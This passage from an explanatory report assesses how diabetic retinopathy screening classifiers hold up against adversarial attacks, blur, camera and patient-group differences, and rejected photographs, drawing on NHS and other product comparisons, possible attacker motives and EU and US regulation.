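Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average at which a bell curve has a share p of its area to the left. If p is 0.5 or lower, the software gives no answer. Because p is an estimate, the certificate has a chance of being wrong, which was 0.1% in Cohen and colleagues' tests. The certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so a diseased eye that the software wrongly classifies as healthy can also have one.

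If σ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and p is 0.99, then R is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. Attack experiments on eye images usually limit the change to each pixel rather than the length of the whole change. Changing all 150,528 values of a small colour photograph by one step in 255 produces a change of length √150,528/255 ≈ 1.52, which the certificate doesn't cover. Even if all 100,000 copies got the same answer, p would be about 0.99993 and Φ⁻¹(p) about 3.81, so σ would have to be at least 0.40, or 102 brightness steps, to cover this change.

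Such noise could easily hide a microaneurysm. If one covers nine pixels and is 20 steps darker than the retina around it, the noise averaged over those pixels still has a standard deviation of 102/3 = 34 steps, so random dark spots of the same size would be common. Voting over 100,000 noisy copies doesn't solve this, because the network classifies each copy separately. Large haemorrhages would be easier to detect, so a smoothed classifier might find severe retinopathy but miss the early disease that screening is meant to catch.

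*Certifying Adapters* (2024) reports the same trade-off for images in general, finding that less noise often gives better certified accuracy, but only against smaller changes. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) shows a large loss of accuracy on ImageNet. An ordinary network classified 83.4% of photographs correctly. With noise of σ = 0.5, a system that relied mainly on a network trained for certification classified about 60% correctly, and it could certify a correct answer against changes of length up to 1.5 for only 28.2%. The two networks also differ in design, so noise may not explain the whole loss.

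Another approach uses a diffusion model to remove the adversarial noise before classification. In a retinal image, the model might erase microaneurysms, which are small dark spots that can resemble noise, or add false ones.

*Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applied randomised smoothing to software that outlines structures in medical images. Three brief searches found no test of this method on retinal photographs or scans, though one may exist. A useful test would measure sensitivity separately for each grade of retinopathy as the noise increases, to show whether the classifier stops detecting early disease before advanced disease.

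### What a defence test should report

A developer who says that a defence works should report at least the following:

- Sensitivity and specificity on the same clean images before and after the defence, at the threshold the clinic will use.
- Sensitivity under attacks that try to hide disease, and specificity under attacks that try to create false alarms. A single accuracy figure can conceal a failure in one direction.
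- The perturbation limit in brightness steps of the original image, with results at several limits. Accuracy should fall to zero when the limit is large enough. If it doesn't, the attack is probably broken.
- Attacks computed on the complete defended system, including any filter or detector, with enough rounds and restarts that adding more makes no difference. At least one attack should be adaptive, and at least one should work without the system's gradients.
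- The number of patients and images, and confirmation that no patient's images, or altered copies of them, appear in both training and testing. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 attacked photographs right, its true accuracy under that attack could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.

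## Blur, exposure, cameras and patient groups: errors without an attacker

Eye classifiers also make mistakes on photographs that nobody has tampered with. Some come from faults in the image, which occur when the patient moves, the flash lights only half of the retina, a small pupil lets in too little light, a cataract scatters the light, or software compresses the file too heavily. Others occur when a clinic's cameras or patients differ from those in the training data.

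The effect of image faults is easier to test than the effect of moving to a new hospital. Researchers can blur a photograph and compare the classifier's answers before and after, because the eye and its correct grade stay the same. In a new hospital, the camera, the patients, the share of eyes with disease and the doctors who set the correct grades all change at once. If accuracy falls there, part of the reason may be that those doctors grade more strictly.

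### Added blur and noise

The strength of the blur matters a great deal because blur removes small lesions first. Suppose the centre of a microaneurysm is 20 brightness steps darker than the surrounding retina, and the darkness fades outwards as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. Blurring the photograph with another bell curve, of standard deviation s pixels, divides this difference in brightness by 1 + s². The centre is then 10 steps darker than the retina with s = 1, 4 steps darker with s = 2, and only about 1 step darker with s = 4. A haemorrhage that was equally dark at its centre but ten times as wide would still be 17 steps darker after the strongest of these blurs.

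*Quasi-multimodal-based pathophysiological feature learning for retinal disease diagnosis* (2026) used the mildest of the three, s = 1. The accuracy of its retinopathy grader fell from 84.2% to 83.1% with blur, 82.5% with sharpening, and 82.6% with a mix of random stretching, shifting and rotation. The paper calls this strong robustness to clinically relevant faults, but such small losses are unsurprising with so little blur. It also uses sharpening to represent the effect of pupil dilation, which is odd because the usual problem with a small pupil is a dark or unevenly lit photograph.

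The effect of a given s also depends on image size. Shrinking a photograph from 1,824 pixels high to 224 makes each new pixel as wide as about eight original ones, so blurring the small version by 1 pixel is like blurring the original by about 8.

*Look at What Matters* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test. The network reduces each photograph to 14 scores for lesion-like patterns and calculates the grade only from a weighted sum of those scores. It learns the patterns from the doctors' grades alone. During training, one copy of the network processes the clean photograph, while a second copy processes a blurred, noisy or lower-resolution version and learns to match the first. The table gives quadratic kappa (1 is perfect agreement with the doctors' grades), averaged over three datasets the researchers left out of training.

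| Training method | Kappa, clean | Loss under blur | Loss at half resolution | Loss under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.648 | 0.053 | 0.059 | 0.065 |
| Lesion scores without the matching step | 0.690 | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.056 |
| Lesion scores with the matching step | 0.704 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.036 |

The matching step almost eliminated the loss from blur. But the researchers trained the network on the same three kinds of fault that they then tested, so the result doesn't show how it would handle uneven lighting or heavy compression.

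Without the matching step, blur reduced the lesion-based network's performance more than the ordinary network's. That makes sense, because a grader that depends on small lesions should perform worse when blur hides them. A small loss under blur can therefore be a bad sign. The classifier may still detect the lesions despite the blur, or it may never have relied on them, as RETFound's results with painted-over lesions suggest for that model.

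The main results in both papers use one strength for each fault, whereas the standard corruption benchmark for everyday photographs uses five. The results therefore can't show where accuracy starts to fall sharply. Both papers tested only fundus photographs, and OCT scans have faults of their own, such as speckle.

### AdvBlur and unseen datasets

In *AdvBlur*, Kanagalingam, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025) used blur to try to teach a network not to grade an eye from its background colour or lighting. They blurred copies of the EyePACS photographs so heavily that the vessels and lesions vanished and only the background remained. They then trained a ResNet-50 to give each of the five grades a probability of 20% on these copies, the equivalent of "don't know". Despite its name, the method involves no attack or adversarial examples.

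AdvBlur averaged 82.6% accuracy on photographs from two types of camera left out of training, compared with 75.2% for ordinary training on the same three other cameras. AugMix, a general technique that mixes several random distortions of each photograph, reached 81.4%. On Messidor-1, Messidor-2 and APTOS, AdvBlur averaged 68.7% and AugMix 65.1%.

These gains depended heavily on the kind of blur. When Kanagalingam and colleagues switched to any of three other kinds, average accuracy on the outside datasets fell to about 57%. They inspected the blurred images and found that these blurs hid the vessels and other features less completely, so the network may have learned to output "don't know" for images that still showed useful detail. With smaller training sets, AdvBlur beat an earlier method called DRGen in one of three cases.

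The AdvBlur paper also reports that removing the lowest-quality photographs from the data barely changed average accuracy. It concludes that low-quality images have little effect on the method, but it doesn't measure how accurately the method grades blurred photographs.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues did, after rebuilding AdvBlur from its description. It lost 0.063 of kappa under blur, slightly more than ordinary training. This is less surprising than it sounds, because AdvBlur teaches a network to give up when a photograph has no detail left, which is no help in grading one that is slightly out of focus. The researchers also trained each method on five datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth:

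| Dataset left out of training | Ordinary training, kappa | AdvBlur, kappa | *Look at What Matters*, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGADR | 0.462 | 0.434 | 0.551 |
| APTOS | 0.795 | 0.811 | 0.846 |
| DDR | 0.737 | 0.746 | 0.777 |
| IDRiD | 0.745 | 0.759 | 0.785 |
| Messidor-2 | 0.783 | 0.789 | 0.849 |
| DeepDRiD | 0.740 | 0.708 | 0.755 |
| Average | 0.710 | 0.708 | 0.761 |

A rebuilt version of AdvBlur did no better on average than ordinary training. This casts doubt on how widely the original gains apply, but it doesn't directly refute them, because the rebuilt version used a different network and several training datasets instead of one.

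After ordinary training, scores were 0.795 on one unseen dataset and 0.462 on another, a far larger gap than the 0.053 lost to blur. Learning to cope with blur also did little to improve scores on unseen datasets. Removing the matching step from *Look at What Matters* raised its loss under blur from 0.004 to 0.081, but lowered its average on unseen datasets only from 0.761 to 0.749. A developer who has solved one of these problems can't assume the other is solved.

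### Eight products in an NHS screening programme

Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran the largest test on real patients, reported in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025). They tested eight commercial products on about 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London in 2021 and 2022. No vendor had used the screening programme's images to develop its product.

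Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues (2024) describe the files in *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images*. The files were much messier than a public dataset, ranging from 150 × 300 to 6,000 × 4,000 pixels and including pictures of eyelids and hands. All were JPEGs, a format that saves space by discarding fine detail. An uncompressed photograph at the most common size, 2,736 × 1,824 pixels, takes up about 15 megabytes, but no file in the set exceeded 3.8 megabytes.

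The researchers invited 25 vendors, and 17 did not take part. (The New Indian Express' *Bengaluru med-tech firm's AI system demonstrates high accuracy* gives the number invited as 32, but the paper lists 25.) Rudnicka and colleagues' *Supplementary appendix* (2025) lists the reasons vendors gave for withdrawing: they were not confident that their software would do well on these images, they couldn't deliver it within six months, or it gave no result specific to retinopathy. The appendix doesn't match reasons to companies. Google and Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, were among the 17. If some vendors stayed away because they expected poor results, the eight that remained probably make the industry look better than it is.

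In the table, a product "flags" a visit if it finds any retinopathy, rejects the photographs as too poor to judge, or fails for a technical reason. The final human grade is the standard. For the last three products, the final column is calculated from the published totals.

| Product in Rudnicka and colleagues | Referable disease flagged | Referable disease flagged, age 75 and over | Visits without referable disease flagged | Visits that people could not grade, flagged |
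|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 88.9% | 44.0% | 64.9% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.5% | 39.8% | 95.9% |
| Eyecheckup | 95.8% | 93.7% | 60.1% | 77.0% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 76.2% | 13.5% | 36.2% |
| NEC | 98.7% | 97.9% | 69.5% | 83.7% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 85.2% | 25.5% | about 56% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 82.2% | 19.1% | about 51% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 81.9% | 24.6% | about 56% |

All eight products flagged at least 95.8% of proliferative retinopathy. Most of the difference in the first column comes from mild retinopathy with disease at the macula, of which the products flagged between 79.5% and 98.3%. NEC missed the least disease, but it also flagged 61.4% of the visits in which human graders found no retinopathy. That may be acceptable if a human grader checks every flagged visit, as the researchers intend, but not if each one leads to a hospital appointment.

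A classifier's results in one clinic may not predict its results in another. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software* (2026) reports 100% sensitivity and 99.81% specificity for referable retinopathy with a portable camera. In London, MONA detected 84.2% of referable disease and correctly cleared 86.5% of visits without it. The two studies count disease differently and may have used different software versions or thresholds. In the first study, one experienced nurse also took all the photographs, which isn't possible in a national programme.

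An earlier American comparison found an even wider spread. *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* (Cleland, Tufail and colleagues, 2025) puts the sensitivities of seven products at 51.0% to 85.9%, below what their vendors had reported. The vendors had insisted on anonymity, so no hospital could tell which product was which. Cleland and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the London study, want every such test to name the products. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* describes a test in Tanzania that did so, but included only four of the 26 systems first identified.

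### Age and ethnicity

Comparing age groups gives a rough idea of how image quality affects these products, because older patients more often have cataracts and small pupils, which make images worse. In London, human graders couldn't grade 6.8% of visits by patients aged 75 and over, compared with 0.6% at ages 30 to 44.

The products' errors changed with patient age in different ways. Among patients without referable disease, DRISTi flagged 25.4% of those aged 30 to 44 and 66.4% of those aged 75 and over, while the share of referable disease it flagged hardly changed. MONA's false-alarm rate rose only from 11.4% to 16.9%, but the share of referable disease it flagged fell from 88.5% to 76.2%. Poor photographs thus seem to lead to extra work with DRISTi and missed disease with MONA. First-line human graders also did worse with older patients, referring 97.7% of active proliferative cases at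 ages 30 to 44 but 91.7% at 75 and over.

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the products performed equitably across patient groups. This is reasonable for moderate or worse retinopathy, where each product's sensitivity usually varied by less than 2 percentage points between groups. It is less convincing for referable disease as a whole, because Retmarker flagged 87.6% of cases in White patients and 80.3% in Black patients.

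False alarm rates varied more, and not always in the same direction. Among patients without referable disease, DRISTi flagged 54.4% of White patients and 37.8% of Black patients, while EyeArt flagged 35.8% and 48.1%. Age explains little of DRISTi's gap. The White patients were older on average, but applying DRISTi's false alarm rate for each age band to the ages in each group predicts a difference of about 3 percentage points, and the actual difference was almost 17. Retinal pigmentation, which affects how a photograph looks, is one possible cause.

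Most laboratory experiments can't check for differences between patient groups. According to *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging* (2025), fewer than 20% of public retinal datasets record characteristics such as age, sex or ethnicity.

### Why rejected photographs must be counted

A gradability check rejects photographs that are too poor to judge. *Explainable Fundus Image Curation and Lesion Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) describes simple measurements for this check. An average brightness below about 30 to 70 out of 255 suggests underexposure, and one above about 160 to 200 suggests overexposure. Filters can also pick out the vessels or measure how sharply brightness changes at edges. Each measurement can miss some defects. For example, if half of a photograph has a brightness of 20 and the other half 200, the average is 110, which looks normal.

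The check turns some wrong answers into rejections, which makes an unchanged classifier look more accurate. Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 100 have referable disease. The photographs of 900 people are clear, and the software finds 76 of the 80 cases among them. The other 100 have poor photographs, and the software would find 10 of their 20 cases.

Without a check, the software finds 86 of the 100 cases, a sensitivity of 86%. With a check that rejects all the poor photographs, it finds 76 of the 80 cases it grades, and a vendor can report a sensitivity of 95%. If the clinic sends everyone with a rejected photograph to a specialist, 96 of the 100 cases reach one, along with 80 healthy people. If the clinic asks them to come back and nobody does, only 76 cases reach a specialist.

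Nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand tried Google's retinopathy system in 2018 and 2019. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, reported that the system rejected 393 of the 1,838 photographs (21%) from the first six months. Most of the clinics had no room the nurses could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small. Under the rules, patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist even if their eyes were healthy, which could mean travelling to another hospital.

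In London, where staff use drops to widen the pupils, human graders found 2.8% of visits ungradable. The two rates aren't directly comparable because one counts photographs that software rejected and the other counts visits, which usually include several photographs.

The London results also show the opposite failure: software passing photographs that it should perhaps have rejected. Of the 5,622 visits that people couldn't grade, MONA flagged 36.2%, so almost 3,600 ended with a result of no disease. Some may have been right, but nobody knows how many. The sensitivities in the first column of the table exclude these visits.

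The study also counts every rejection as a positive result, so a product that rejected every photograph would score 100% for sensitivity. Fajtl and colleagues planned to examine rejection rates by patient group, but the published tables don't separate rejections from findings of disease, so readers can't tell whether DRISTi rejects many older patients' photographs or mistakes the haze in them for retinopathy.

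### What ordinary errors reveal about attacks

Even a perfect result in London would be little evidence that a product can resist attacks. If it had made no mistakes in all 201,438 fully graded visits, its error rate on similar patients would almost certainly be below 1 in 67,000, but every photograph from those visits could still have an adversarial version one brightness step away. Both can be true because, as the linear example showed, random camera noise will practically never line up the way an attack's changes do.

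A poor result is more informative than a good one, because accuracy on the most damaging change in a given range can't be higher than accuracy on a random one. If a classifier is right on 80% of photographs with a random amount of blur from some range, it will be right on at most 80% when an attacker chooses the amount from that range. The same is true of deliberate changes in exposure. But the result doesn't limit accuracy under a PGD attack with a limit of 2/255, because that limit excludes most blur.

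A gradability check offers little defence against such an attack either. A perturbation of one step changes the average brightness by at most one step and leaves the vessels as visible as before. The check may also be a neural network that an attacker can fool, as in the *FGR-Net* experiment.

It remains unclear whether adversarial training helps classifiers of eye images handle ordinary faults. It made classifiers worse on everyday photographs with fog or altered contrast, which is a bad sign. Xu and colleagues tested it on fundus photographs, but their result is inconclusive because their defended classifier may have given every photograph the same grade. A fair trial would compare PGD training, training on blurred and badly lit copies, and a combination of the two. It would test each network on attacks, on several strengths of each fault, and on photographs from another camera.

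Clinics can also add an eyesight test. It doesn't depend on the photograph, so tampering with the image can't change the result. Rudnicka and colleagues calculated the effect of also flagging everyone whose eyesight was 6/12 or worse, meaning that they need to be 6 metres away to read what a person with normal sight reads at 12. Together, MONA and the eyesight test would flag 88.1% of referable disease, up from 84.2% with MONA alone, and about 80% of the visits that people couldn't grade, up from 36.2%. False alarms would nearly double, from 13.5% to 26.0%. Many people with treatable retinopathy still see well enough to pass the eyesight test.

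## Screening systems in use: motives, access, product tests and law

An attacker in a clinic would need a motive and access to the photograph, the model or both, whereas an attacker in a laboratory study already has the photograph and often the model.

### From the camera to the referral

In a typical screening service, a nurse or technician photographs the eyes, the camera's computer saves the files, and a network carries them to a hospital archive or a company's server. There the software resizes each photograph, checks that it is good enough to grade, classifies it and sends back a result.

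| Point in the process | What an attacker would need | What works against the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Physical access and one pattern that works on every patient | Staff may see the pattern, and it affects everyone |
| Storage and transfer | Permission to change files before the software reads them, plus the model or a good substitute | Anyone who has kept the original file can compare the two |
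| Software | Control of the server or of the company's updates | The company's own security and testing |
| Report | Permission to edit results | Records of who changed what, and doctors who look at the photograph |

Adversarial examples are mainly useful to someone with access to the camera or the stored files. An attacker who controls the software can change its threshold instead, and one who can edit the report can enter a different result. Finlayson and colleagues point out that adversarial attacks let people who only submit images influence the output without access to the model or the computers running it. That makes staff who handle the photographs more plausible attackers than a distant hacker.

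Resizing and file compression can weaken a fine perturbation, and an outside attacker has to guess how the software does both. The clinic usually doesn't see the classifier's score, so an attacker working by trial and error would learn only whether each attempt had crossed the threshold.

### Payment and other motives

Finlayson and colleagues argue that medicine is unusually exposed to adversarial attacks because diagnoses determine payments. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and they cite one estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Doctors and hospitals bill insurers with a code for each diagnosis and procedure, and some choose codes that pay more than the patient's condition justifies. Finlayson and colleagues expect insurers to start requiring that an algorithm confirm certain diagnoses before they pay. Anyone who could secretly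 alter the algorithm's output could then influence those payments. They see a similar incentive in drug trials, where a company could alter scans to make its drug appear to work.

They give two examples from eye care. In one, an insurer has to cover vitrectomy, an operation that removes the gel inside the eye, whenever software confirms diabetic retinopathy. The insurer adds perturbations to photographs of mild disease so that fewer patients qualify. In the other, an ophthalmologist sticks a universal adversarial patch on the camera lens, and an outside company's software then finds disease in every patient.

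Neither example is convincing as it stands. Surgeons reserve vitrectomy for advanced disease, such as heavy bleeding into the gel inside the eye or a retina that is being pulled loose, so a mild positive result wouldn't normally lead to one. The example would work better with specialist appointments. The patch on the camera's front lens would be badly out of focus, because a fundus camera focuses on the retina. Finlayson and colleagues added their patches to image files rather than photographing them through a lens. A clinic where every patient tested positive would also attract attention; in Vassallo and colleagues' Italian clinic, the software flagged about a quarter of patients.

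Their strongest technical argument is that specialists often disagree about borderline images, so an attacker who alters only those can expect a reviewing doctor to accept the result. Borderline images also tend to score close to the threshold, where a smaller perturbation is enough to change the classification.

Finlayson and colleagues also argue that medical images are highly standardised, so an attack needn't work under changing light and angles, as an attack on a self-driving car must. Standardisation matters little to an attacker who alters the file after the camera has taken the picture. The London screening files, which included images of eyelids and hands, also suggest that images from real clinics are less standardised than this argument assumes.

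Shared architectures are a more serious concern. Finlayson and colleagues expect most medical classifiers to have public architectures, because peer review and publication matter in validating and approving diagnostic tools. Public architectures would help an attacker build a substitute model. But their transfer attack used a substitute with the same architecture as the target, and outsiders may not know how closely a company's product resembles a published network.

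The last argument is that hospitals update software slowly. In 2013, most American hospitals still used diagnosis codes from 1978, although the replacement had come out in 1990. Switching was expected to take up to 15 years and cost large centres up to $20 million each. But diagnosis codes are used throughout a hospital's records and billing, whereas a company that grades photographs on its own server can update the software for all its customers at once. Choosing a defence to include in the update is harder, because those tried so far either reduce accuracy or have not been tested against a strong enough attack.

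### Simpler kinds of fraud

A dishonest clinic can commit fraud without a gradient-based attack. It can bill for an examination that never took place or submit a photograph of somebody else's diseased eye. Finlayson and colleagues mention a Florida dermatologist who performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures without attacking any algorithm and received a 22-year prison sentence.

They reply that swapped photographs are easier to catch than altered ones. The vessel pattern in a retina is about as distinctive as a fingerprint, so an insurer's software could compare a new photograph with the patient's earlier ones, or search past submissions for the same eye under another name. A photograph altered by a small perturbation would pass both checks because its vessels stay in place.

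This is a good reply where insurers run such checks, but a new patient has no earlier photographs to compare, and a search of past submissions can't match an eye that nobody has submitted before.

A clinic that only wants more referrals can get them even more easily by taking bad photographs. In the Thai clinics that tried Google's system, the rules required every patient with a rejected photograph to be referred to a specialist. A blurred photograph is also still of the right patient, so it could pass an identity check, although the blur may hide some of the vessels the check needs.

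Blurring a photograph does not help a diseased eye pass as healthy, at least where rejected photographs lead to a referral. Adversarial perturbations are therefore most useful for hiding disease. This would benefit insurers trying to avoid costs, services under pressure to refer fewer patients, or someone who wants to harm a particular patient, but not doctors paid for each procedure. Many of those who would benefit would struggle to get access to the image files.

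Finlayson and colleagues recommend better algorithms and changes to how hospitals handle images. A camera could store a hash of each photograph when it takes the picture. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, so anyone could later check whether the file had changed. Ordinary compression or resizing also changes the hash, so the hospital would have to keep the original file and check that. The method would not detect a patch on the lens, because the patch would already be in the photograph when the camera calculated the hash.

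They also suggest having an independent organisation process the raw images, so that neither the clinic nor the insurer can alter them first. Both measures would need common standards, which American healthcare lacked at the time. Five companies held about half of the market for electronic health records and hundreds of others shared the rest, with no common way to verify that a file was intact. But unlike adversarial training, neither measure changes the classifier, so neither reduces its accuracy.

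### Incidents and tests of commercial products

In May 2023, Zbrzezny and Grzybowski reported that they could not find a description of a real adversarial attack in medicine. They had used several commercial models in earlier research and repeatedly offered to test them jointly with the companies that owned them, but none of the companies agreed. They explained that a successful attack would show how to improve a product and would not discredit it.

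The two researchers considered attacking products through the ordinary interface, by uploading altered photographs as a customer would. Their reasons against it were that the company might notice a dozen or so photographs that looked identical, that the tests would be expensive, and that they could not publish the results. They were instead attacking another research group's model, which was not in commercial use.

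The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none has happened. Software with 87% sensitivity will miss about 130 of every 1,000 people with referable disease, with a standard deviation of about 11, so nine extra misses would be hard to distinguish from chance. Most clinics couldn't count the misses anyway, because people would have to regrade the photographs of patients the software had cleared. Even if someone found an altered photograph, the missed diagnosis would look like an ordinary software error unless the original photograph still existed.

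Large attacks would be easier to notice, though perhaps not at once. Hiding all 25 cases of referable disease in the Italian clinic would have reduced the number of flagged patients only from 271 to 246. Staff would have become suspicious when specialists kept finding nothing wrong with those patients. The lack of reported attacks up to 2023 is therefore reasonable evidence against attacks on that scale, at least where specialists report back, but weak evidence against the alteration of a few photographs.

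This clean record is also no evidence that the products are robust, because an easily fooled product would have the same record if nobody had tried to fool it. The NHS comparison showed that some companies will let outsiders test their software on a large scale and publish the results by name, but it used only ordinary photographs.

Adding attacked photographs to such a comparison would be fairly simple. Researchers could compute perturbations on public retinopathy networks, mix the altered copies with ordinary photographs, and compare each product's answers on the original and altered versions. If a product got 300 photographs right and changed none of its answers on the attacked copies, its true failure rate under that attack would probably be below 1%. The result wouldn't apply to an attacker who has the product's parameters. To test that case, the company would have to run a white-box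 attack itself or give the testers access to the parameters under a confidentiality agreement.

### How attacks compare with ordinary misses

Software with a sensitivity of 87%, about the same as IDx-DR in its main trial, would detect 870 of 1,000 people with referable disease and miss the other 130.

If attackers successfully altered the photographs of 1% of the 870 patients whose disease the system would have found, it would miss about 9 more patients, for a total of 139. A five-point fall in sensitivity, caused for instance by a new camera or an unsuitable defence, would add 50 misses.

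| | Cases found | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 870 | 130 |
| Successful attacks on 1% of detected cases | about 861 | about 139 |
| Sensitivity five points lower, no attack | 820 | 180 |

A defence that lowers sensitivity by five points but stops every attack would therefore reduce the total number of misses only if attackers would otherwise have hidden more than 5.7% of the detected cases (50 out of 870). If it stopped half of the attacks, the break-even point would be about 11%. Finlayson and colleagues raised this trade-off in 2018 and called for researchers to quantify it. The loss can be larger than five points. In Ilanchezian and colleagues' experiment, the adversarially trained network's sensitivity was about 11 points lower than the ordinary network's.

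The 1% is an assumption, and nobody knows the real figure. It could be zero in most clinics but far higher in one place if somebody tampered with a system that handles every photograph.

At the same success rate, attacks that cause false alarms would affect more patients than attacks that hide disease, because most people screened are healthy. The software in the Italian clinic correctly cleared 780 patients and detected 25 cases. Successful attacks on 1% of each group would have caused about eight more false alarms and hidden an average of 0.25 cases.

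Counting misses also gives each one the same weight, but targeted misses may do much more harm than ordinary ones. The products in the London comparison caught nearly all proliferative retinopathy, so most of the disease they missed was milder. An attacker can choose a patient with severe disease that the software would almost certainly have caught. Nine such patients could lose more sight in total than 50 people with moderate retinopathy that is detected at the next screening.

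An attacker can also alter a patient's photographs every year, which would remove the second chance of detection that many patients get after an ordinary miss. At 87% sensitivity, a patient with unchanged disease would have a 1.7% chance of being missed two years in a row if ordinary misses were independent. The true figure is probably higher, since an eye missed once may well be missed again. The victims of an attack might also all come from one clinic or insurer, and an average over the whole programme would hide that.

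A programme with a limited budget should probably start by measuring ordinary errors and protecting its image files, because file protection doesn't reduce sensitivity. A defence that changes the classifier needs a stronger case, which should include how much more disease the classifier would miss.

### European law

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The required measures include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that use adversarial examples. The 2021 proposal, as quoted by Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, covered only preventing and controlling such attacks. A separate paragraph of the article requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidental errors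 and faults.

Article 15 doesn't specify a perturbation limit, a test or a minimum accuracy under attack. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Companies must state their product's accuracy in the instructions, but the article doesn't explicitly require them to include accuracy on attacked images.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" poorly describes some of the most likely attackers. For example, an ophthalmologist who submits altered photographs is an authorised user of the system. A regulator could read the sentence about adversarial examples as covering insiders, because it doesn't repeat the phrase, but others could dispute that reading.

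Article 15 does not yet bind eye-screening products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). For AI covered by the EU's medical device regulations, Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) gives the new deadline as 2 August 2028.

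The amended Act applies to products already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore keep selling a 2027 product to private clinics without ever meeting Article 15, as long as it did not change the design significantly. Retraining a network to resist attacks might count as a significant change, which would give the company a reason not to do it.

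Article 15 may never fully apply to these products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a new provision that lets the Commission limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 15, where the law for a particular kind of product already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements and products this affects.

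A separate Commission proposal of 16 December 2025 would move medical devices to a part of the Act where only a few of its provisions apply directly, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery there, but not medical devices.

On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to back removing requirements that appear in both the AI Act and device law. According to *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, on the Romanian news site Calea Europeană, the committee wants the Commission to write tailored rules for medical AI instead. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with the Council would follow, so none of this is law yet. The new rules could keep the duty to deal with adversarial examples, weaken it or make it more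 precise.

### American law

In the United States, binding but general cybersecurity duties already apply to medical devices. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Cybersecurity Premarket Submission Deficiencies* (2026) explains that Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires companies to have processes that give reasonable assurance that a device and its related systems are secure, and to list the device's software components. Breaking these rules is a prohibited act. According to Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), the FDA applies the section broadly, to any device with software and the capacity for a connection such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, which would include most eye-screening systems.

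Neither of those duties mentions adversarial examples, so the detail comes from FDA guidance, which is not binding. The current version of FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* dates from 3 February 2026. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* lists adversarial training, input checks and anomaly detection among the agency's recommendations. It also advises companies to submit threat models that cover AI-specific risks. A threat model sets out who might attack a device, how they could reach it and what harm they could do.

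The FDA has also written guidance specifically for medical AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). In July 2026 it was still a draft marked "Not for implementation", and the FDA had put the final version in the lower-priority half of its list of planned guidance. A company may ignore a recommendation such as adversarial training, but it must still convince the FDA in some other way that its device is reasonably secure.
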